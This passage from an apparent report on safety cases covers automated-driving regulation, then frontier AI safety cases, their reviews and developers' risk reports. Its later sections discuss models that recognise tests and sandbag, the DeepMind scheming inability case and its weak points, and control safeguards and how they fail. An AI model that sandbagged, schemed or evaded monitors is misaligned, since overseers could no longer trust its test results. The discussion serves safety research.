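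AI-generated defeaters are also difficult to judge. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports low agreement between two experts on the defeaters' quality. Software that learns to match one expert's scores may therefore often disagree with the other expert.

Yu and colleagues asked four models to review whole cases from health care, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and included them in the models' instructions. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models identified some real problems, but they sometimes invented others or wrote comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. That conclusion may be out of date, because all four models are much less capable than those available in late 2026.

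Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a review can do well on all three and still miss the most dangerous flaw in the case. Newer models won't solve this measurement problem. A developer who wants to rely on an AI reviewer needs to know what share of serious flaws it misses. Researchers can measure this by planting flaws in a sound case.

The planted flaws also have to resemble the ones the author is likely to make. Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies, so an AI reviewer may overlook the flaws in a case that AI drafted. Suppose human authors leave 100 flaws in a set of safety cases and an AI reviewer catches 90% of them, so 10 remain. If an AI author leaves only 50 flaws but the reviewer catches just half of them, 25 remain. The AI-written cases end up with more flaws, even though they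 started with fewer and the reviewer caught most of the flaws in the human-written ones.

An AI reviewer may catch more of these flaws if it has different information from the author. For example, it could receive the raw drill records without the author's summary. Developers should not count an AI reviewer as an independent check on an AI-written safety case until someone has measured how often the author and reviewer miss the same flaw.

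## What regulators and standards now require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two instruments for automated driving systems (ADS) that centre on the safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). At least in countries that approve vehicles before sale, the instruments require someone outside the company to judge its safety argument.

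### Two UN instruments

The two instruments share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Authorities in most member countries approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), GTRs are non-binding templates, and each country decides whether and how to adopt them.

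Both cover any system that performs the whole driving task within its ODD, including one that asks a person to take over at the limits. They exclude driver assistance that a person must supervise, such as Tesla's.

The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members do so, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen to wait. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the treaty process for the regulation takes longer. The GTR has existed since the June vote but changes nothing until a country adopts it. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each member of the 1998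 treaty should start the process of adopting the rules, and explain in writing if it finds that it cannot.

### How the requirements fit together

In March the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the minutes in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Testing serves mainly as evidence for the safety case.

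Suppose the campus shuttle's developer applies for approval. The developer's safety management system has to cover the shuttle's whole life, so it would specify who looks for hazards and who can stop a software release. Internal and external auditors check the system periodically. The developer tests the shuttle in simulations, on a track and on roads, and has to show that each test environment is credible. Late amendments to the GTR, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), require the developer to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools. If a simulator can't reproduce camera glare, its results are no use as evidence of how the shuttle drives in low sun.

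In the safety case, the developer then explains why the results support the claim that the shuttle is free from unreasonable risk. Once the shuttle is in service, the developer monitors it, reports safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities and uses what it learns to revise the list of hazards.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes some of the performance requirements in the January draft of the GTR. One requires the ADS to try to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid. Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed this requirement, because its software braked hard only when that could prevent the collision. Another is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No finite number of tests can prove that, so the developer has to argue that the system meets the requirement.

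Vehicles must also record safety data in a form that authorities can retrieve. The late amendments require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Such a recording would probably have shown the dragging in the San Francisco accident, and officials who retrieved it would not have depended on Cruise's account.

### What "unreasonable risk" means

The UN rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they give no figure for how safe that is. The drafting group revised its guidance on this phrase in July. According to the GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summary, the driver is a "general concept", and each manufacturer explains how it has applied it. Manufacturers may model how such a driver would react, define the behaviour expected of one, or combine approaches. The guidance does not presume that any approach is better.

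The choice of approach could decide the outcome. Two comparisons of Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers in San Francisco used benchmarks that differed almost sixfold. Careful drivers are harder to measure because nobody keeps separate crash records for them. If the driver is modelled instead, the result depends on the assumed reaction time. In the Cruise accident, a driver who reacted to the first collision within 1.5 seconds would have had room to stop, but one who took three seconds would not. A manufacturer that picked the slower driver could have argued that its car did as well as a human.

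An assessor should therefore ask for the result under several reasonable benchmarks. If the shuttle passes under only one, the safety case must include a very good reason for choosing that benchmark.

### Who assesses the case

Under Regulation No. 185, the assessor is the national approval authority or an outside body it designates, called a technical service. The GTR has to work in countries without such an authority, so the late amendments replaced one reference to the authority with the word "assessment".

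Assessors may audit the company and demand demonstrations or further tests. They will not repeat the whole test programme, but even a few tests can be valuable. Suppose the shuttle's developer reports thousands of passed tests, but 5% of them were really failures. An authority that reran 60 of the reported passes, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false pass. Sixty successful reruns would be weak direct evidence that the shuttle is safe, but good evidence that the developer's records are broadly accurate.

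Mutual recognition makes the assessor's skill more important. In a January discussion recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, the British representative explained that the draft regulation's competence requirement applies only to the authority granting an approval, not to those receiving it. This saves countries from repeating one another's work, but one weak assessment can let the same flaw onto the roads of every country that relies on it, a common-cause failure of their approval systems.

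The assessors will also start with incomplete instructions. The guidance document is due for adoption in March 2027, about two months after the regulation could take effect. In September, Britain reported that Regulation No. 185 had some requirements with no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that matched no requirement.

The British government and its vehicle approval agency have also considered whether a supplier could get approval for an ADS separately from the vehicle. One audit could then cover several vehicle models. But they warned that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Some tests would also have to wait until the system is in the vehicle, because a detector that works with one camera position or set of brakes may not work with another.

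### Four layers and one list of hazards

The manufacturer supplies most of the information in the management system, the tests, the safety case and the monitoring, although these resemble four separate slices in the Swiss cheese model. Outsiders can also add information to each.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer supplies | What outsiders can add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Procedures and records | External audits |
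| Credible testing | Scenarios, simulation tools and results | Tests that the authority chooses |
| Safety case | Hazards, claims and argument | The assessor's own search for defeaters |
| In-service monitoring | Data from the vehicles, and the first decision about what to report | Police reports, complaints and data that the authority retrieves |

If the shuttle's developer never considers a child hidden behind a parked van, its simulations and safety case will omit that hazard. In-service monitoring won't record the near misses because the shuttle's sensors don't detect the child. An auditor might well find that everyone followed the hazard procedure. This one omission leaves a hole in all four layers, which may remain until an outsider asks about parked vans or a shuttle hits somebody.

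The reporting rules can also depend on the safety case. A July revision to the guidance says that a vehicle fails to reach a safe state if, for example, it does not respond as defined in the manufacturer's safety case. But the defined response may itself be dangerous. Cruise's car, for example, was carrying out a planned manoeuvre when it dragged the pedestrian. That injury would presumably have required a report anyway, but a near miss during the same manoeuvre might not have. The drafters postponed work on cases in which a vehicle's choice of stopping place contributes to a collision.

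Better indicators could make monitoring less dependent on crashes. The European Commission tested two simple ones on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. An analyst who used the distance to the vehicle ahead to compare a random crash with a random stretch of normal driving would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). However, most alarms based on this distance would still be false, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing.

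The four requirements are therefore far from independent, but they don't rely entirely on the manufacturer's claims. How much protection they add depends largely on how often authorities use their mostly optional powers, such as ordering their own tests.

### What the first version leaves open

The working group's successor has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. Japan wants it to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's mistake or find its cause. Japan has proposed identifying the problems first and writing requirements later.

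The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI in vehicles through an audited "AI management system" instead of technical requirements. This would save a lot of work, because AI products would not need special tests and authorities would not have to reapprove a model after each update. However, an update can make a model fail in the same situations as another safety layer, and an audit of the company's procedures is unlikely to reveal that. Authorities could reasonably skip full reapproval but still require a test of all the layers together.

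Britain has proposed considering requirements for what an ADS does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. For the campus shuttle, this would cover times when the supervisor is busy with another vehicle.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road safety group ETSC want stricter rules for handing control to a driver. Under their proposals, the system would keep the vehicle safe until the handover is complete and could take control back if the driver is not managing. The system would treat drivers as engaged only if they respond appropriately as well as look at the road. The test-track experiment in which drivers watched an obstacle and still hit it supports this requirement.

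### The EU and the public as test subjects

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles in a predefined area, such as a campus shuttle, vehicles on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. Approval authorities or their technical services check the manufacturer's safety management system, its scenarios and its test results.

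Parts of the regulation address problems the shuttle also faces. Its examples of critical scenarios include low sunlight glaring into cameras. After an emergency stop, a remote operator may request that the stationary vehicle move to a better position at no more than 6 km/h, which is the kind of task that suits a remote supervisor.

The EU defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. This seems less demanding than the UN's careful-driver standard, because manual driving includes driving by people who are tired or drunk. Read literally, the definition also lets a manufacturer offset a higher risk to one group with a lower risk to another. Suppose human drivers in an area injure 90 occupants and 10 cyclists a year, and automated vehicles would injure 40 occupants and 30 cyclists. Total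 injuries would fall from 100 to 70, but injuries to cyclists would triple. A safety case should report the risk to each group separately.

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU regulation allows these vehicles to be approved before the uncertainty about them is resolved. It limits where they drive, tests the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts, and relies on road tests and surveillance after sale. Eriksson argues that this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in an experiment.

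The description is accurate, but no approval process could avoid the problem entirely, since only a large fleet can drive far enough for its death rate to be compared with that of human drivers. Regulators can still control how many people they expose to an unknown fault and how quickly they would learn of it. The EU initially limited the number of vehicles a manufacturer could have approved. In March 2026 it lifted the limit for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet* (2026). Parking is a sensible place to start because cars move slowly in car parks. Eriksson's objection will be stronger if the EU lifts the limit for city streets before it has good data from smaller fleets.

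### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without them. A company could meet the first aim but undermine the second. If its cars crashed half as often per mile as the cars they replaced, but people travelled three times as far in them, there would be 50% more crashes. The draft principles therefore need a measure of total harm as well as harm per mile.

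The act also gives the government sources of information that the manufacturer doesn't control. It creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes, not to assign blame, and it makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information. Cruise's silence about the dragging shows why such an offence could be useful. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

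China plans a mandatory national standard. Its representative told the UN working group in January that the Chinese rules build on the GTR draft and add more detailed provisions to suit the national regulatory system. The added detail should make manufacturers easier to compare, but it could also encourage them to design for the listed requirements and look less hard for other hazards.

### The United States

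American law makes it difficult to adopt the GTR directly. Federal vehicle standards must set objective requirements, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles' compliance. A maximum stopping distance suits this system because two laboratories should get the same result, whereas two assessors could disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. NHTSA could set an objective requirement that every manufacturer have a safety case with certain headings, but this would not ensure that the argument is sound.

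Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead planning objective tests of particular driving skills and updating its voluntary guidance on ADS. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and dealing with emergency responders. NHTSA is accepting comments on these topics until 31 July 2027, so final guidance is unlikely before then.

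In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The United States applies the idea of unreasonable risk mostly after vehicles are sold. NHTSA can order a recall when a defect creates such a risk, even if the vehicle met every standard. Companies can therefore introduce new designs quickly, but there may be no convincing evidence of a defect until someone is injured.

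### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

Regulations require manufacturers to have a safety case but give limited guidance on writing one. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is mainly a long set of prompts. It sets no pass mark for the vehicle and prescribes no particular technology. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise accident, led the original drafting.

Each clause lists prompts, which are topics that the safety case should address, with examples and common pitfalls. Some prompts are mandatory. A developer can omit "required" ones only if they don't fit the product, and "highly recommended" ones only with a stated reason. The rest are optional. For the shuttle, a prompt about hidden road users could lead the developer to consider the parked van. An independent assessor then checks that the case covers the prompts and that its arguments and evidence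 are adequate. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators.

Because the prompts come from outside the company, they can reveal hazards missing from its own list. They also make the safety case a more independent layer than if the same team had thought of every question. But if the whole industry uses the same prompts, companies may all miss the same hazards. Developers can also treat the prompts as a form to fill in, a habit Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases.

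ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends two older road-vehicle standards to AI components. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that fall short without any fault. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI component, manage its data through a defined life cycle, analyse its errors, build an assurance argument and continue to check the component after release. These steps resemble those in York's AMLAS guidance, and both documents leave the developer to justify how good the component has to be. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can issue before experts agree on a full standard.

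A related document, BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, covers the whole system. It gives guidance on design, testing and activities after deployment, but exempts any automated driving system already in operation or under development when it was published. The companies with the most vehicles on the road may therefore have less reason than others to follow it.

### Ships and clinical software

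The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has taken a similar approach. Its draft code for autonomous ships sets goals for functions such as navigation instead of prescribing equipment. The operator defines the conditions in which the ship may run by itself, much like an ODD, and assesses the risks. Under a 2025 timetable, a voluntary code was due in 2026 and a mandatory one would be in force in 2032. The voluntary period should show which goals owners and inspectors interpret differently. Stopping, the shuttle's simplest defence, may be dangerous for a ship in a busy channel or a storm.

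In England, two standards require safety cases for clinical software. DCB0129 requires one from the manufacturer, and DCB0160 requires another from the hospital or other organisation that uses the software. Each organisation keeps a hazard log and appoints a clinician to oversee the work. The hospital's case can cover things the manufacturer doesn't know, such as whether tired night staff check an AI's reading of an X-ray. But it adds a layer of protection only if the hospital does its own analysis, because copying the manufacturer's hazard log also copies its omissions. Neither standard requires a regulator to approve the safety case before the software is used.

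### Arguments or tests?

Tests with pass marks are easy to check, apply equally to every company, and let the public see what a vehicle has passed, but a short list of them covers few of the situations an ADS can meet. A shuttle that mishandles 5% of situations has a 36% chance of passing 20 randomly chosen tests. If the developer knows the tests in advance, it can train the software to pass them without making it much safer in other situations. A safety argument can cover situations the tests leave out and can be adapted to new designs.

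But a safety argument's value as a safeguard depends on its reviewers. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports. Two careful reviewers of published safety cases found mostly different fallacies. Approval authorities will need people who understand machine learning, statistics and vehicle engineering, but manufacturers can usually pay such people more.

Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't catch what the assessor misses. Tesla asked for its European safety file to remain confidential, and other companies have similar commercial reasons to ask. Authorities could still publish the top-level claims, the benchmark for human drivers, the main assumptions and the indicators for each claim, since little of this would help a competitor copy the software.

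Comparing manufacturers is even harder. One may use a model of a careful driver and another crash statistics, and both may conclude that their vehicles carry no unreasonable risk. A buyer or a city council can't tell from this which vehicle is safer. Using the same tests for all manufacturers would help, even if those tests alone were a poor basis for approval.

The best arrangement is probably a safety case together with a few compulsory tests, some of which the authority chooses and keeps secret until test day. For instance, every robotaxi should have to show that it stops for a school bus, because the situation is foreseeable and the right response is clear. The tests would give the assessor evidence that doesn't come from the manufacturer, and the safety case would have to cover everything else.

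Governments in most of the largest car markets supported the UN rules, but their support isn't evidence that the rules will reduce injuries. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, so no vehicle on the road has approval under it. Comparing crash rates in countries that adopt the rules at different times could eventually provide evidence, but only if those countries record mileage as well as crashes and start before the first approvals.

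## Safety cases for general-purpose AI

The safety case for a vehicle covers one kind of machine doing one job, whereas a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no fixed use. The same model might help a student with an essay, write control software for a factory and answer a nurse's question about a drug dose. Since about 2024, developers and researchers have been trying to adapt safety cases to such models, mostly with catastrophic risks in mind.

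### Hazards without a task

The campus shuttle's developer can look for hazards at each decision the shuttle makes on a known route, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't work this way because the harm from a mistake depends on what somebody later uses the model for. A wrong number in an essay loses a student a mark, but in a prescription it could kill a patient. Developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, therefore tend to start by asking whether the model has an ability, such as breaking into computer networks, that would be dangerous almost anywhere.

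*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes other differences from conventional engineering. Engineers write aircraft software to a specification and freeze it after certification, whereas developers train a language model to predict text and find out afterwards what it can do. The model's behaviour depends heavily on the instructions, documents and software tools around it, so a test of the model alone may be poor evidence about a product that contains it. A company that builds on another developer's model may not control when that model changes.

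A language model may also recognise that it is taking a test. It might then behave better than it would in use, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task (sandbagging). Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. If it completes 1,000 tests without a failure, only about 100 of them resembled real use. By the rule of three, those 100 support an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, but the developer wouldn't know there were so few and would calculate a bound of 0.3% from all 1,000.

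### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sort the possible arguments into four types.

| Argument | Claim | Typical evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Tests in which experts try hard to draw out the dangerous ability | The model has the ability, but the tests didn't reveal it |
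| Control | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | Attempts to get past the filters, monitoring and access limits | Several safeguards share a weakness |
| Trustworthiness | The model behaves well even though it could cause great harm | Its behaviour in varied settings and studies of its internal workings | The good behaviour stops outside tests |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | The advisers' record on questions with known answers | The advisers and the model make the same mistakes |

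Developers need the later arguments as models become more powerful. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on inability, which has fairly well-established methods. They warned that models would eventually cross dangerous thresholds. Developers would then depend on the other arguments, which did not yet have such methods, and the stakes would be higher.

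According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, given the right tools and access. OpenAI therefore can't argue that the model is incapable of a serious cyberattack, and has to rely on safeguards.

A control argument depends on several layers of safeguards, so its author has to show how often the filters, monitors and human reviewers miss the same thing. Lee and colleagues distinguish limits that engineers impose, such as cutting off internet access, from limits that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. The first kind is much easier to argue for, because engineers can check by conventional means that a connection is missing, whereas a refusal is learned behaviour and can fail in cases that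 nobody tested.

Controls can also weaken over time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes ways people could become less able to oversee AI. In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

### An inability argument, step by step

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed it from outside the company. The argument has four steps:

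1. The claim is that the Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming.
2. To cause such harm, a model would need two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops less skilled employees from doing severe damage. The other is situational awareness, meaning a basic grasp of its own circumstances.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tasks designed to represent these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.
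4. It therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

If scheming requires both abilities, the conclusion holds even when the tests are wrong about one of them, so the two sets of tests work rather like two layers of defence. But sandbagging could defeat both sets by making a model appear to lack both abilities, and Barrett and colleagues found no proof that Gemini wasn't sandbagging. Suppose each set of tests has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances were independent, both sets would mislead 1% of the time. If sandbagging accounts for half of each 10%, both would mislead at least 5% of the time.

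The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release made the trading firm Knight Capital send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. These accidents are good evidence that ordinary oversight can miss a single, very damaging change. But Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and neither accident shows how often oversight would stop someone who intended to do damage.

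The reviewers had to set a threshold because Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". They also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it, or whether anybody had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy the model. The reviewers considered the tests moderate evidence that the model was bad at the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use.

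The reviewers judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be unfair if it was only a research exercise. They praised its explicit argument and Google DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. The review took six people about one day a week for three months. A developer that updates its models every few weeks would need a much faster process, or reviewers who start work before the model is finished.

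### Criticism from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases more generally. Their main complaint is that AI researchers mostly write the argument for a finished model, and the argument amounts to saying that tests found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, engineers argue that a system is safe to use because of careful decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument. For a language model, such decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning is harder for people to follow.

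Feakins and colleagues also object to how some AI researchers define harm. Clymer and colleagues, for example, consider catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only at that level of damage. In conventional practice, it is a hazard from the start, and the analyst then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The conventional approach is better because a small failure may have the same cause as a catastrophic one and is much easier to study.

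One example safety case starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that goal, it addresses two hazardous events: the model has abilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction, or it pretends to share its developers' goals. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with supporting evidence for each control. For instance, developers cannot remove everything relevant to weapons from the training data, so they train the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is imperfect, so they add further safeguards, and somebody then has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

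The example shows how to organise an argument, but it covers only two hazards and draws its evidence from general research rather than tests of one real system. It also leaves acceptable risk hard to define for a harm that could end humanity, because the severity may seem infinite. Feakins and colleagues suggest the ALARP test helps here, but no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite gain, so somebody still has to set a limit.

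Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers can't justify safety cases by citing the success of safety cases in safety-critical industries unless they also adopt those industries' methods. That is a fair point, but the evidence of that success is itself weak, so departing from tradition isn't necessarily a mistake. The case for starting the safety argument early is stronger, because a developer can still change the training data before training begins.

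### The BIG argument

A developer can show that a model lacks certain dangerous abilities without showing that it is safe in a particular hospital. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect the two claims. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the structure includes York's SACE and AMLAS methods.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a general-purpose model to suggest drug doses in intensive care. The top level of the safety case is an ethical argument that the system distributes benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fairly. This argument would fail if, for example, one group of patients bore the risks and got none of the benefits. The next level is a system argument about the hospital, including whether tired staff will notice a wrong dose. Below that, one argument covers any training done to adapt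 the model for dosing, along with the data used, and another covers the underlying general-purpose model.

For the general-purpose model, Habli and colleagues redraw the four types of argument in GSN. For each dangerous ability, the developer argues either that the model can't cause unacceptable outcomes or that controls reduce the risk. Trustworthy behaviour and AI advisers count as controls, so a developer can combine them with other safeguards. The developer also has to define "unacceptable outcomes" and explain what makes an adviser credible.

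Habli and colleagues illustrate the links between levels with a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can seriously harm patients. The model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Researchers then changed the model's inputs and penalised large changes during training, which reduced the rate to 8%. Identifying the hazard took medical knowledge and reducing it took changes to training, so neither doctors nor programmers could easily have solved the problem alone. But 8% is still well above the clinicians' rate, and the comparison doesn't show whether patients would do better.

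The structure also helps with failures that affect many products. Habli and colleagues compare dangerous abilities to common-cause failures because these abilities are a problem in any application. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, their defences may all have the same hole, and each hospital's safety case could miss it.

Hospitals can't complete the bottom level of the safety case by themselves, because they need evidence from the model's developer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a trial with a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The company would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose model, but frontier developers don't supply safety cases to customers. If the company set out its own argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the diagram would have a hollow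 diamond, which marks an unsupported claim, where the developer's evidence should be.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that arguments about general-purpose models are at an early stage and lack independent scrutiny. Their examples come from separate projects, so they don't show that anyone can complete the whole structure for one real system.

### What 112 studies leave out

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies available by August 2025. Most of the safety cases in them used test results to support a conditional claim, for example that a system is safe within stated limits.

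In many safety cases, developers claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline was safe. Relying on such comparisons can also let standards slip. If a developer accepts each new version that makes at most 5% more errors than the last, the tenth update could make 63% more errors than the original, so the developer also needs a fixed limit on errors.

The studies often did not report how recent the tests were, how much they covered or whether they were independent of one another. At most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after deployment, a serious omission for systems that change often. Lee and colleagues propose templates that require the author to state the baseline, the threshold, the standard of evidence and the events that require a new assessment.

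These findings describe published research, not the safety cases companies use internally. Several of the studies aren't specifically about AI, and Lee and colleagues had to infer how some of the studies fitted their categories. Lee and colleagues treat the problems as fixable, while *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI.

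### What developers have published

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google reassesses a later version if it is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. It compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, so a series of small improvements should eventually trigger a reassessment. But an update that made refusals less reliable without making the model more capable would not trigger a reassessment under this rule, so another check would be needed to detect it.

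Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective judgement. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as "highly uncertain" because there was so little data.

Anthropic publishes what it calls risk reports. The first was a trial run, and the company's policy did not yet depend on the result. In it, Anthropic (2025) assessed whether its Claude Opus 4 model might take harmful actions of its own that contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. An internal team and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with access to unpublished material. According to Anthropic, both agreed with the risk level but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

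Anthropic gave the same rating to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That month, METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that models of this kind were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. This part of the report therefore failed as a safety case, although its conclusion was probably right.

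The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and Anthropic publishes a new one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen conversations, and revised an earlier rating because of it. The headline of The Next Web's article gives the scale: *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap was a latent condition of the kind Reason described. Finding it required checking that the filters were on, because testing how well they worked would not have revealed it.

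Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic states in the report that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The models might therefore have crossed the old threshold, though there may be good reasons for the change. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the report but has not done so.

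OpenAI publishes system cards, which report tests and safeguards for each model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. Feakins and colleagues point out that such cards present risk reduction only implicitly, so readers have to work out why the test results support the claim. OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Astra card less than a month after releasing the model, adding results from revised tests and an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that use the model. A safety case would also require OpenAI to explain why the earlier argument still holds for these agents.

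Outsiders often can't check the evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its safeguards. To check it, researchers would need the attempts, the marking scheme and the exact version of the model, but developers typically withhold the attempts and leave out the marking scheme. Developers can have good reasons for this, since publishing the attempts could help attackers. Giving reviewers confidential access, as Anthropic did with METR, is a reasonable compromise.

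Google DeepMind's document on scheming has the structured argument that a safety case needs, but it gives little detail about the environment. Anthropic's risk reports come closest to the full definition, although some of their evidence is weak. System cards mostly provide evidence for a safety case, not the case itself.

### Seven alignment techniques and how they fail

Developers who argue that a model is trustworthy usually rely on alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing AI not to cause harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether several of these techniques would fail under the same conditions. If they would, using them together would add little protection.

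Dung and Mai chose seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another model does the rating, using written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than the supervisor.
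- AI debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined results, and repeats the process.

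They then judged whether each technique was vulnerable to seven conditions.

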